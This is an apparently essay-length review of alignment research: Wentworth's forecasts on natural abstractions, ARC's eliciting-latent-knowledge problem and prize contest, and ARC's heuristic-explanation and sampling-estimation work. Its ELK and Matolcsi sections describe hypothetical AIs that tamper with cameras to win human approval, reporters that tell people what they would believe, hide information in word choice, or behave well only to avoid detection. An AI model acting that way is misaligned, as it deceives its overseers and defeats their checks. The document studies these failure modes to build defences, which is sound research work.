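Much of Wentworth's early optimism came from seeing other researchers take up similar work. In the 2022 update he wrote that ARC founder Paul Christiano and MIRI's Scott Garrabrant had independently arrived at roughly the same problem he had. He also thought that interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, were approaching it from the experimental side. He took this as a sign that a paradigm was forming, somewhat faster than he had expected, and gave his 40% forecast that the field would come to work primarily on decoding the internal language of networks.

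The period he gave for that forecast ended in December 2024. That month he wrote that he had "largely given up" hope of the field settling on a paradigm soon, and that he now put the probability of a good outcome "definitely below 50%". He gave no firm number and did not explicitly mention the 40% forecast. Interpretability had grown, but it remained one approach among many, and he disliked its direction. Most interpretability researchers were studying language models, which he called a mistake. He argued that a network trained on images starts closer to the physical world, because text is already a human description of it. A researcher who finds a link between the words "human" and "dog" in a language model still has to work out what it implies about actual people and dogs.

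Several readers who knew the field disagreed. One replied that an image is a messy grid of coloured dots, seen from one angle in one light, whereas text comes already sorted into concepts that people understand. Another thought the choice between images and text hardly mattered at this stage, because the general laws of how networks learn are presumably similar for both. Wentworth answered that this sorting is what researchers most need to understand. In 2022 he had expected interpretability researchers to adopt his view of the problem fairly quickly, but two years later they were still disputing its premises.

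Missing a 40% forecast isn't a serious failure, since Wentworth thought he would probably miss it. His forecast of a paradigm by about the end of 2026 mattered more, and he had largely given up on a shared paradigm with two years to go. Other people do work on related ideas. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, called condensation, and the "Platonic representation hypothesis" of Minyoung Huh and colleagues alongside Wentworth and Lorell's own paper. But these few related theories fall far short of the common roadmap and tools that Wentworth had predicted.

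He responded by planning to do more of the work himself, with help from a narrower group. Earlier in 2024 he and Lorell had estimated that they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel roughly on track. He thought this plausible because working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive as working alone. Neither figure comes with a method of measurement, so a reader cannot tell next year whether they have achieved the increase. The estimate is still an admission that at his current speed he was far behind, when in 2022 he had thought he was on schedule or slightly ahead.

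He softened the admission by saying that his results were far beyond what he would have expected in 2020 from himself and one other person. That may be true, but 2020 is before *The Plan*, and readers have no record of what he expected then. Under his three-year estimate, he was also due to have settled the core concepts by the end of 2024, but he did not say whether he had.

### The winter that did not come

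Wentworth's odds also depend on how much time he has. In December 2024, his estimate of that time depended on whether the excitement over OpenAI's o1 and o3, models trained to reason at length before answering, was justified. His best guess was that it was overblown. In that case, he expected an AI winter, a slump in funding and interest, within "the next year or so", and thought AI able to improve itself without narrow limits was about ten years away. If the excitement was justified, he expected such AI in two to three years.

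No AI winter had come by October 2026, and investment in AI and the abilities of leading systems had kept growing. Wentworth had expected a winter only if the models were overrated, so its absence is evidence for his other scenario, with two to three years left, rather than simply a failed prediction. The evidence is moderate because he had called a winter likely, not certain.

In 2021 Wentworth wrote that he would change strategy a lot only if AGI were 18 to 24 months away, and would then build the best system he could with whatever understanding he had. He repeated the threshold in 2023. On his faster schedule from December 2024, self-improving AI would arrive between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. By December 2025 it would have been 12 to 24 months away, about the point at which he had said he would change strategy. The 2025 update was the time to say whether he still believed that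 schedule, but it contains no new dates. Wentworth wrote that if time is short he and Lorell will have to hand some work to AI, but that they mostly plan to stay with foundational questions until very late. A reader asked how his timelines had changed and suggested that about five more years seemed plausible.

### Looking for the next foothold

The 2025 update mostly describes what is missing. Wentworth called natural latents arguably "the only rigorous foothold" anyone has on the core problem, and said the main task was now to find the next one. He described two ways to search for it. One is to start from physical systems and ask which of their properties make certain summaries useful, as in the gas example. The other is to start from trained networks and look for general laws about how patterns in the data end up inside them.

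The approach through physical systems is further along, but large questions remain. Natural latents can help identify which variables belong in a high-level description, such as the temperature and pressure of a gas, but they do not supply the laws that relate those variables or explain how to generate a realistic example of the details from a summary. Wentworth also wanted to know why engineers and scientists so often draw systems as boxes joined by lines, and whether every natural abstraction fits that format. One reader suggested that people draw such diagrams only because human minds cannot follow too many interacting causes at once. If so, the format has little to do with nature, which is the possibility Wentworth most needs to rule out to support his hypothesis.

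For the approach through networks, Wentworth thought singular learning theory, or something like it, was probably a necessary tool. The theory uses the geometry of a network's possible settings to explain what it learns. A reader objected that its standard form describes an idealised learner that considers every possible setting at once, while real training moves in small steps from its current setting. The idealised learner might favour a solution made of a thousand parts that are useless until all are in place, but real training would almost never find it. The reader still thought the theory was a good place to start.

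Wentworth gave no odds in the 2025 update and did not mention his eight-year estimate. By that estimate, he should have finished the core concepts a year earlier and had four years left to put them into practice. Instead, he described natural latents as the first core piece of a future theory and said he did not know what the next would look like. He had warned that theory and practice would overlap, so the three-year mark was never a strict deadline, but a theory with one core piece after four years is clearly behind schedule.

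The reader who complained that Wentworth was making little progress relative to his stated beliefs was comparing the 2025 update with the threefold to fourfold increase Wentworth had said he needed. This reader thought Wentworth had jumped from a few examples to a theory of everything, a fault Francis Bacon found in the followers of Aristotle. As a result, the reader argued, natural latents lump together things that linguists learn to separate in their first course, such as a particular tree and the general concept "tree". Another reader doubted that any single theory of concepts exists, and compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy, since both involve a great many separate ideas. This second reader guessed that at least 10,000 people had contributed as much as Wentworth to the understanding of concepts. The first reader strongly disagreed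 and ranked Wentworth's writing on the philosophy of alignment above nearly everyone else's.

The second reader also objected to the plan's last step, retargeting the AI's search. This step assumes that an AI's goals are stored in one place where somebody can replace them, but human goals seem to be spread across the mind's habits, drives and principles. The reader imagined editing a person alone on an island so that they would spend 50 years on one problem in number theory. Sooner or later the person would ask why they were doing it, and an edit that stopped them asking would probably damage the thinking they needed for the mathematics. A third reader answered that people can easily work out what they would do if they had very different goals, so the part of the mind that makes plans may be easier to redirect than it looks. If the second reader is right, Wentworth could not carry out his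 preferred plan even with a complete theory of natural abstractions.

These objections concern where the research will lead, not any test it has already failed. The closest thing to a test is Wentworth's own forecast of a workable paradigm. If his December 2025 account of the theory is accurate, he would need an unusually good year to meet even the weaker version of that forecast, in which he has a paradigm but others have not adopted it. He posted each of his last three reviews in the final three days of December, so the next one should appear just as the forecast falls due.

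## The Alignment Research Center's test for eliciting latent knowledge

Wentworth's plan depends on finding which of an AI's own concepts are the ones people care about. Paul Christiano and his colleagues at ARC were working on nearly the same problem. Wentworth judged his progress mostly by his own sense of how the theory was going, whereas Christiano's team tested every idea against the worst case.

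*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the problem and the test. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting an AI to report what it knows, even when a human looking at the same evidence would believe something else.

### The diamond and the camera

The Alignment Research Center's example is a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has too many sensors and moving parts for its owner to operate, so an AI operates it. The core of the AI is a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate best.

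But people rate only the footage, so a sequence of actions that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, gets as good a rating as one that stops the thief. More cameras would help for a while, but a capable enough AI might find a plan that fools all of them.

The predictor must in some sense have the missing information, because it could not correctly predict what a hacked camera will show unless its calculations took the hacking into account. The owner would like to use that information to find out whether the diamond is still there, so ARC adds a reporter, a second part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language.

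The reporter is hard to train because people can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, such as those in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. At least two kinds of reporter would answer all the training questions correctly. A "direct translator" finds whatever in the predictor's calculations represents the diamond and turns it into an answer. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the footage would conclude and gives that as its answer. If a thief later leaves a perfect fake on the pedestal, the translator will answer that the diamond is gone, while the simulator will answer that it is safe.

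The training data don't favour the translator, because the two reporters give the same answers whenever people are right. If people label even a few examples wrongly, the data favour the simulator, which copies their mistakes.

Translation is easy if the predictor's concepts resemble ours. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator can find the diamond's coordinates and check whether they lie inside the vault. But a network might represent the world in ways that no short rule connects to "diamond" or "vault". ARC calls finding the right connection "ontology identification", and Christiano and colleagues consider Wentworth's version of the problem essentially equivalent. They could not say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of what remained to be solved in ELK.

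### What counts as a failure

A proposal fails if anyone can describe one plausible case in which it breaks down. The Alignment Research Center writes in a summary of its methods that it is unsatisfied with an algorithm if it can see "any plausible story about how it eventually breaks down".

The case does not have to be likely. For most of their argument, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. They expect real networks to be much messier, but they reject any method that fails on a Bayes net, because an AI could reason this way about some things.

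Whoever proposes the case has to show that the AI understands the question, that its answer is clearly wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. Borderline cases do not count, so a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake is a fair test, but one who replaces its atoms one at a time over many years is not. The proposal must also add only a little to the cost of training the AI, because otherwise developers would have an economic reason to use the unsafe version.

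ARC has no formal definition of what an AI knows. Christiano and colleagues did not expect to have one until the problem was solved. In the meantime, they wrote, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". They argued that this did little harm for the time being, because every existing proposal had failures that nobody would dispute.

### One proposal and its repairs

ARC treats the research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a possible world and a bad reporter that the training might produce there. The builder can object that the breaker's story contradicts itself, but if the objection fails, the builder needs a new proposal.

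The builder first proposes training the reporter on easy questions and hoping it also answers hard ones honestly. The breaker's counterexample is the human simulator, a reporter that predicts what a human would answer instead of reporting what the model knows.

The builder then has a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. The operator knows what really happened and can label the footage correctly. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses and the operator uses number 9. The observers check only for numbers 12, 17 and 90 and conclude that all is well. A reporter that copies their conclusion gets the answer wrong, so training should push it towards honesty.

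The breaker now imagines a reporter that simulates an extremely thorough human who checks for all 100 weaknesses. This reporter answers every training question correctly. But when the AI tampers with the camera by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows, the simulated human doesn't notice.

So the builder adds AI assistants that help people do science until those people know such facts too. ARC assumes, for the sake of argument, that these assistants are honest. The breaker replies that training a network may uncover some facts with far less computation than anything resembling human science would need. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why. With the same amount of computation, the predictor would still have learned facts that people and their assistants had not, and the reporter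 could simulate the best-informed human possible with that much computation.

Finally, the builder proposes searching directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. This could close the gap in knowledge, but the breaker points out that the best picture might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond. People could then make excellent predictions but still be unable to label the training examples.

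The breaker had to make stronger assumptions each time. At first, the breaker only had to assume that people can miss a hidden fake. By the end, the breaker had to assume that the AI's best model of the world doesn't include ordinary objects.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that better training data would not be enough and turned to the reporter's internal workings. One idea was to penalise complicated reporters. This might favour a translator, which needs only something like a dictionary between two sets of concepts, over a human simulator, which needs a whole model of how people reason. But the breaker can make the predictor so large and strange that the dictionary is longer than the model of a human. The researchers found no penalty that worked in every case, though they thought some made it harder for a human simulator to succeed.

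### The prize contest

In early 2022 ARC invited the public to act as builders, offering between $5,000 and $50,000 for a good proposal. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), a proposal had to survive every counterexample ARC had already listed, so that ARC would need to find a new one, but it did not have to solve ELK. Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) that the contest was mostly a way to find people ARC might hire. At the time ARC consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu.

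ARC judged 30 proposals in the first round and awarded $70,000 to eight people, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022). Karnofsky would have received another $15,000, but his seat on the board made him ineligible. By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results* (2022). It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800. Nobody won the $50,000 ARC had offered for a proposal that was new to it and either was especially promising or could be broken only with a new idea.

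ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, but it had already considered most of the approaches. The overlap is only weak evidence that few other approaches exist, because ARC had asked all the entrants to start from the same report.

The most common idea among the winners was to reward the reporter for answers that help a second AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should help with this, while random ones should not. The breaker replied that a dishonest reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words. Some entrants prevented this by removing differences in wording and checking that the answers were consistent. ARC then had to suppose that the reporter could hide the information in answers about things people cannot check, such as events on the far side of the moon. ARC gave prizes to proposals that required this second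 reply, and at most an honourable mention to those that the first reply defeated.

Sam Marks, who won $20,000, suggested requiring the reporter's answers to change smoothly. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera, with a film of the diamond playing on it, taking one second on his first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of video, so nobody can see it happen. A human simulator's answers would change abruptly from "stolen" to "safe" between the ninth attempt and the tenth, although almost nothing in the room had changed, while a translator would keep answering "stolen". ARC's counterexample was a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so with this predictor the translator's answers would be the ones to change abruptly.

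Other families of proposals met similar replies.

| Proposal | ARC's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. | The reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers and picks one of the stories that would fit the footage. |
| Penalise a reporter whose workings could help someone predict what people believe. | The reporter is a human simulator in scrambled form, which nobody can adapt for that purpose. |
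| Limit how much of the predictor's state the reporter can read. | It sometimes takes less information to tell what people will believe than to tell what is true. |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it, removing the details that would reveal what people will believe. | The most efficient compression may itself work by simulating a human. |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors, so that honesty carries over from each to the next. | A predictor may develop a new way of representing the world, for which simulating a human is easier than learning a new translation. |

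### Why ARC works on the worst case

Christiano and colleagues fear that a method which works on AI of roughly human ability could fail soon after AI passes that level, before anyone has time to develop another. Researchers might also get no clear warning, since the failure may be hard to study until the danger is close. The team therefore wants a method that works however large AI systems become and whatever they learn.

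They also think that such an ambitious goal may make the research easier. A theorist can test many proposals on paper in the time an engineer would need to build and test one. In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano adds that a method meant to work everywhere has to work in simple, extreme examples, which are easier to think about than real networks. Even if the search fails, experimenters should learn from it which failures to watch for.

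The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges that this approach may completely miss methods that exploit the structure of realistic networks. This could be a serious drawback if Wentworth is right about natural abstractions. If an AI shares our concept of a diamond, only a short dictionary is needed to translate its concepts into ours, and a simple penalty on complicated reporters might be enough to produce an honest one. The penalty still fails ARC's test, because an AI with stranger concepts is possible. Christiano and colleagues thought large language models might mostly use human concepts, and they expected a practical best guess at ELK to use many of the ideas they had just rejected. Failing ARC's test therefore shows that a method comes with no guarantee, but not how well it would work on the AI a developer is building.

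Another worry is that people may fail to think of the case that matters. Christiano has compared ARC's method to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how an attacker might learn a secret and only gradually turned them into exact definitions. A reader asked Christiano why the comparison did not make him more pessimistic, given how often systems with security proofs have turned out to be insecure. He said he was not sure, but that in his experience theorists can usually describe such attacks in advance, and the people building the systems don't consider them a priority. He conceded he might become more pessimistic if he worked through actual cases in which an analysis had failed in subtle ways.

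### Partial progress and the choice of judge

The test makes it easy to tell why a proposal failed. A reader can try to show that the counterexample contradicts itself, which nobody outside MIRI could do with the work MIRI abandoned in 2020.

Like other worst-case tests, ARC's test does not measure partial progress well, although the contest supplied a crude measure of it. A proposal earned a prize if ARC could defeat it only by assuming something worse about the world. ARC already had a long list of assumptions, including that the correct translation could be arbitrarily complicated and that people might have no way to discover that the AI had tampered with the camera. A proposal that requires ARC to add an assumption fails in fewer possible worlds than its predecessors. But ARC did not estimate how likely the remaining worlds were, so the list cannot show how much the risk from a real AI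 has fallen.

The test also does not evaluate the agenda as a whole. Christiano and colleagues hoped to end with either a method that appears to work on paper or a case that defeats every method they can think of and undermines their intuition that ELK ought to be possible. The second outcome requires them to change their minds, and no particular number of failed proposals would bring that about.

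The verdicts also depend on who decides what is plausible. Christiano has said that he treats a story of failure as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. He adds detail to see whether the story becomes implausible, but he can do this only a limited number of times before he has to accept it. Another alignment researcher liked the method but doubted he could use it, because he could not reproduce Christiano's intuitions about when to stop. In the contest, ARC both acted as breaker and judged the entries. It admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and said it had no time to correct mistakes. These problems are understandable given ARC's small staff and almost 200 entries, but they make a prize only a rough sign of a proposal's merit.

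In *My research methodology*, Christiano gave a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible story of disastrous failure. In December 2021 he gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year, enough to change ARC's picture of the problem. His co-authors did not all share these numbers, but the group said it was optimistic that by the end of 2022 it would have made significant progress towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

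The joint forecast could hardly fail, since researchers usually learn something about why a problem is hard from a year of failed attempts. Christiano's 25% forecast is more demanding and has a deadline, though ARC would have to judge whether its own picture had changed. His 50% forecast has no deadline, and ARC's test alone could never confirm it, because a proposal that passes may still have a flaw that nobody has found.

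### What ARC has said since

When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the contest, it described ELK as "currently unsolved in the worst case", and it has not since announced a solution. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes most of the ideas in the 2021 report as "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing", though some are related to ARC's later work on heuristic explanations, which are mechanistic accounts of a network's behaviour that fall short of proof. Outside ARC, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) extended ELK to experiments on language models.

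In late 2022 ARC proposed using heuristic explanations for "mechanistic anomaly detection", which means understanding why a result normally looks good and then noticing when it looks good for some other reason. In the vault, footage normally shows a diamond because the diamond is there, and the method would have to detect when it shows one because someone hacked the camera.

This approach has also stalled. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent overview, an ARC researcher writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He lists it as an optional part of ARC's plan, and says that he cannot explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Until someone states the idea more exactly, ARC has no definite proposal to put through its own test. Many of his colleagues still think such a method is possible, but he describes the work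 as "mostly on the back burner" while they study why networks perform well. Neither overview mentions Christiano's odds or the forecast for the end of 2022.

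## The Alignment Research Center's changing criteria for heuristic explanations

ARC's idea for detecting anomalies needs heuristic explanations precise enough to support a numerical estimate, but nobody has yet defined them exactly. Since 2022, ARC has used at least five different standards for a good heuristic explanation. The latest, adopted in 2025, is the first that outsiders can easily test on a computer.

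### An estimate that an argument can change

Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu began this work in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). Mathematicians often estimate a quantity by assuming two things are independent when they know of no connection between them. The assumption may be wrong, so the estimate, unlike a proof, remains open to correction.

Take a logical formula with 20 variables, each true or false, and 40 clauses. Each clause lists three conditions, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is true, or x₃ is true", and at least one of them must hold. A random assignment of values fails a clause only if it fails all three conditions, which happens one time in eight. If the clauses are independent, the number of assignments that satisfy all 40 is about

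2²⁰ × (7/8)⁴⁰ ≈ 5,020.

Suppose someone notices that one clause is "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" and another is "not x₁ or x₄ or x₅". The first fails only when x₁ is false and the second only when x₁ is true, so they never fail together. The chance that both hold is 1 − 1/8 − 1/8 = 3/4, slightly less than the 49/64 that independence gives, so the estimate falls to about 4,920. Someone else points out the clauses "x₆ or x₇ or x₈" and "x₆ or x₇ or x₉", which often fail together because each fails only when x₆ and x₇ are false. Both hold with probability 13/16, so the estimate rises to about 5,220.

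Christiano and his co-authors wanted an algorithm that would do this for any mathematical quantity. It would take the quantity and a set of arguments, such as the remarks about shared variables, and return a numerical estimate. They listed properties it should have, including that its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the parts, and that it should respect proofs, so that a proof that a quantity is at least zero can rule out a negative estimate. They knew of no algorithm with all the properties they wanted, and left open whether a good one exists.

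With this formula, someone who mentions only the overlaps that raise the estimate can push it far above the truth without saying anything false. The Alignment Research Center calls this cherry-picking and listed it among its unsolved problems two years later.

In late 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided the plan into three challenges: formalising explanations, checking whether a given behaviour happens because of a given explanation, and finding explanations for a network's important behaviours. The author expected significant progress on the first two within six months, but thought the third would be harder and named it as the main technical risk.

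The forecast of "significant progress" is vague, but it does not seem to have come true. Mechanistic anomaly detection depends on that kind of checking, and work on it had stalled by 2026. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, wrote in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that attempts to formalise heuristic arguments in a general language had not got very far and that ARC had put them aside. Neither of ARC's later overviews of its research mentions the forecast.

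### Three more criteria

In 2024 ARC proposed surprise accounting, which scores an explanation by adding the surprise that remains after the explanation to the surprise in the explanation's own claims. Both are measured in bits, and a lower total is better. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 on each of 1,000 inputs, when a naive guess would give each output an even chance of being 0 or 1. That is 1,000 bits of surprise, the same as 1,000 heads in a row. Someone points out that the circuit's last step ignores everything before it and always outputs 1. If describing that step takes 20 bits, the score falls from 1,000 to 20. Merely listing the outputs would leave the score at 1,000, because the list itself would take 1,000 bits.

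This is a sensible way to compare explanations, but the Alignment Research Center described it as "an informal framework with many missing details". Because of those gaps, two people could follow the framework correctly and still score the same explanation differently.

The same year, ARC explored a property modelled on the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. Roughly, an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it answers 5,020 for the formula and then, from the same arguments, estimates that this answer is 100 too high, it should have answered 4,920. Any such case is a definite fault. Passing the test means little, though, since an estimator that answers zero to every question also passes.

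The Alignment Research Center (ARC) drew its next criterion from a question by the mathematician Timothy Gowers. In ARC's summary, he asked why mathematicians sometimes believe that an unproved statement is probably true. ARC's answer is the no-coincidence principle, which holds that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the statement of the fact.

In 2025 Neyman published an exact version for computer circuits. A reversible circuit on 30-bit strings gives a different 30-bit output for every input. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves randomly, roughly 1,000 of those inputs should produce outputs that also end in ten zeros, and the chance that none does is less than one in 10⁴⁰⁰. Neyman conjectured that whenever a circuit has this unlikely property, a short piece of advice can explain it well enough for an efficient checking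 program to accept the circuit. To stop the program from accepting everything, he required it to reject at least 99% of random circuits, whatever advice it is given.

The conjecture is precise enough to be proved false, but doing so would be extremely hard. Computer scientists do not know whether every true statement of the form "no input does this" has a short proof. If every one does, the checking program can read the proof, and the conjecture is true. Refuting the conjecture outright would therefore settle one of the best-known open questions in computer science, so ARC could work on this criterion for decades without learning that it had failed.

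### Matching sampling

The current criterion is more modest and much easier to apply. ARC wants to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as it could by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

Sampling works well for common events but badly for rare ones. If an AI does something catastrophic on one input in a million and a tester runs it on a million random inputs, the standard error of the tester's estimate is

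√(10⁻⁶ / 10⁶) = 10⁻⁶,

which is as large as the probability itself. The tester has a 37% chance of seeing no catastrophe at all. Cutting the error to a tenth of the probability would take about 100 million runs.

Someone who understands the network might estimate the probability of a catastrophe far more efficiently than sampling can. Neyman (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, imagines a program that flags an AI's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each holds one time in a million, and an analysis of the AI shows that they are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is about 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this, whereas measuring each condition separately takes about three million. ARC hopes eventually to train an AI to minimize such an estimate, so that it learns to avoid catastrophes that never occurred in training.

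ARC calls its general claim the matching sampling principle. Averaging a network's output over N random runs estimates the mean output with an expected squared error equal to the output's variance divided by N. According to the principle, every network design has an estimator that is at least as accurate in about the time N runs take, for any N. The estimator is given an explanation of the particular network, which can be about as long as the network's list of parameters and need not make sense to a human.

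Neyman noticed that his first draft allowed an explanation to contain the answer, which the estimator could then copy. He therefore required the estimator to be accurate on average over randomly chosen questions about the network, since a short explanation cannot contain all the answers.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not defined. Roughly, it should work out the output from the network's structure, without assuming that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, a crude analysis suggests that its average output is 0, and the estimator finds an output of 1 on each of the 100 inputs it tries. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator should answer 100/1,024, or about 0.1, until it has an explanation that suggests the other 924 inputs behave the same way. Neyman thinks ARC's researchers have strong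 enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic to guide their work, but an outsider who beat sampling with an unusual method would need ARC to rule on whether it qualified.

Neyman argues that heuristic explanations should be able to match sampling in every case because a large discrepancy between a simple estimate and the truth must have a cause. Suppose a circuit takes 100 input bits, and a simple analysis predicts an average output of 0.5 when the truth is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. The cause might be that parts of the circuit share inputs, which the explanation can include, much as in the formula. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation can then list those ten bits, and the estimator can check each combination.

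The argument is plausible, but it means that a failed test can't refute the principle. If an estimator does worse than sampling, Neyman concludes that its explanation must have left out some of the structure. A test can therefore show that a particular estimator is bad, but not that no good one exists.

### What ARC has shown so far

Neyman reported in 2025 that ARC could match sampling on several mathematical problems, including estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random formula like the one above and the volume of the region where randomly placed half-spaces overlap. He believed ARC had also matched sampling for random multilayer perceptrons, but he had only a proof sketch and some experiments. A multilayer perceptron is a simple network in which each layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by a grid of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result. A random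 one is untrained, so its weights still have their random starting values.

He hoped to have the results ready to publish in the coming months, and ARC largely met that schedule. In May 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) presented full proofs and experiments for the random networks. ARC has also described methods for a wider family of problems that includes several of the others.

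The method, cumulant propagation, tracks cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The simplest are the mean and the variance. Higher ones describe how several variables depend on one another and how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the inputs and estimates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, without ever running an input through the network. Tracking more cumulants usually makes the answer more accurate but takes more computation.

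Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their algorithm needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width (the number of units per layer). The result holds on average over random weights as the width grows, for networks whose activation function (the fixed function applied at each unit) is a polynomial. The main experiments used ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero and is not a polynomial. The researchers believe the proofs extend to ReLU but have not shown this.

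In the experiments, the researchers compared each estimate with an average over about 17 billion samples. These are the results for the best versions of the algorithm on networks of width 256.

| Hidden layers | Error compared with sampling, for the same number of arithmetic operations |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Larger than sampling's at the most detailed setting |

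These figures are for squared error. Sampling that spreads its inputs more evenly beat ordinary sampling by at most a factor of ten, so the advantage on shallow networks does not depend on comparison with a weak baseline.

The theory also contributed directly to the result. When the researchers removed two corrections that their error analysis had suggested, the error stopped shrinking as the networks grew wider. Others had already propagated means and covariances through networks, but ARC extended the method to cumulants of any order and proved how accurate it becomes.

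The work comes closest to its purpose when it estimates the probability of rare events. Wu and colleagues added a final step to a four-layer network so that it outputs 1 only when a value passes a high threshold. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, their algorithm estimated probabilities of this output as low as one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation is less accurate than guessing zero for any probability below one in 5,695. The algorithm was more accurate than every alternative they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695.

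The comparison favors the algorithm in two ways. The researchers counted only the operations that an ideal implementation would need, leaving out redundant ones that their own program performs. They also report that some operations that barely affect the count take up most of the program's running time. They expect better engineering to fix this, and they also published timings.

A more serious limitation is that the estimates are designed for untrained networks, which have little practical use. Training gives a network structure, and an estimator that treats the weights as random will miss it. In a small demonstration, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the guarantees no longer hold once training begins.

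In 2025 Neyman reported substantial progress on trained networks with a single very wide hidden layer, where only the final set of weights is trained. The 2026 paper does not solve this case and lists trained networks as a key challenge. It also leaves open whether anyone can match sampling on very deep networks, on narrow networks when the target error is tiny, or when the inputs are real data with no known formula.

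In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls ARC's thoughts on how to identify a network's structure and pass it to an estimator "half-baked", because ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He writes that solving good toy examples would be a huge win and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". Few researchers name a warning sign for their own agenda in advance. This one would be more useful with a date or a particular example, since Winer does not say how long the failure would have to continue.

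Neyman wrote that in 2025 ARC made progress "at the fastest pace that I've seen since I first interned in 2022". By itself, the remark is no easier to check than Nate Soares's 2019 report that he felt less confused each week, and it opens a post that invites readers to apply for jobs at ARC. But Neyman also listed which problems ARC had solved, which it thought it had solved and which it was still working on. The paper that followed within about a year supports his claim about random networks. He also admitted that ARC had previously had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress", so his comparison with earlier years is a matter of impression.

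### Matolcsi's doubts and ARC's answers

Matolcsi left ARC very sceptical that its full plan could work. His biggest worry was about what ARC called empirical regularities, which are facts with no explanation inside the network. He saw no good way to decide which of these facts an explanation should be allowed to include without a deeper reason. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because those words occurred together in its training data. Analysing the network won't reveal a deeper reason, so an explanation has to include this as a brute fact. But if an explanation could also include "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, it would never expose a model that behaves well only to avoid detection.

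He also didn't see how a program searching for explanations would choose where to direct its effort. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the moon circles the earth, but not that gravity explains both. A program that scores better for deeper explanations might use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that plans to deceive people. At the time, ARC called this problem capacity allocation.

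Explanations that refer to goals raise a similar difficulty. For example, people expect a shop to have food because the staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves. In the vault example from ARC's earlier work, an equally short explanation of why the cameras show a diamond would be that the AI is competent and its goal is for them to show one. This explanation is true whether the AI guards the diamond or hacks the cameras.

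In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, Matolcsi recalls that the ARC team often put off its hardest questions until it had dealt with empirical regularities, which it had no real way of tackling. His colleagues usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success, and he thought the true figure was much lower. When he described the research to outsiders, it usually took them only minutes to reach a question he could not answer, such as what it means for an argument to explain a behaviour. If a researcher could not answer this after a year on the project, nobody outside could have told whether ARC was succeeding.

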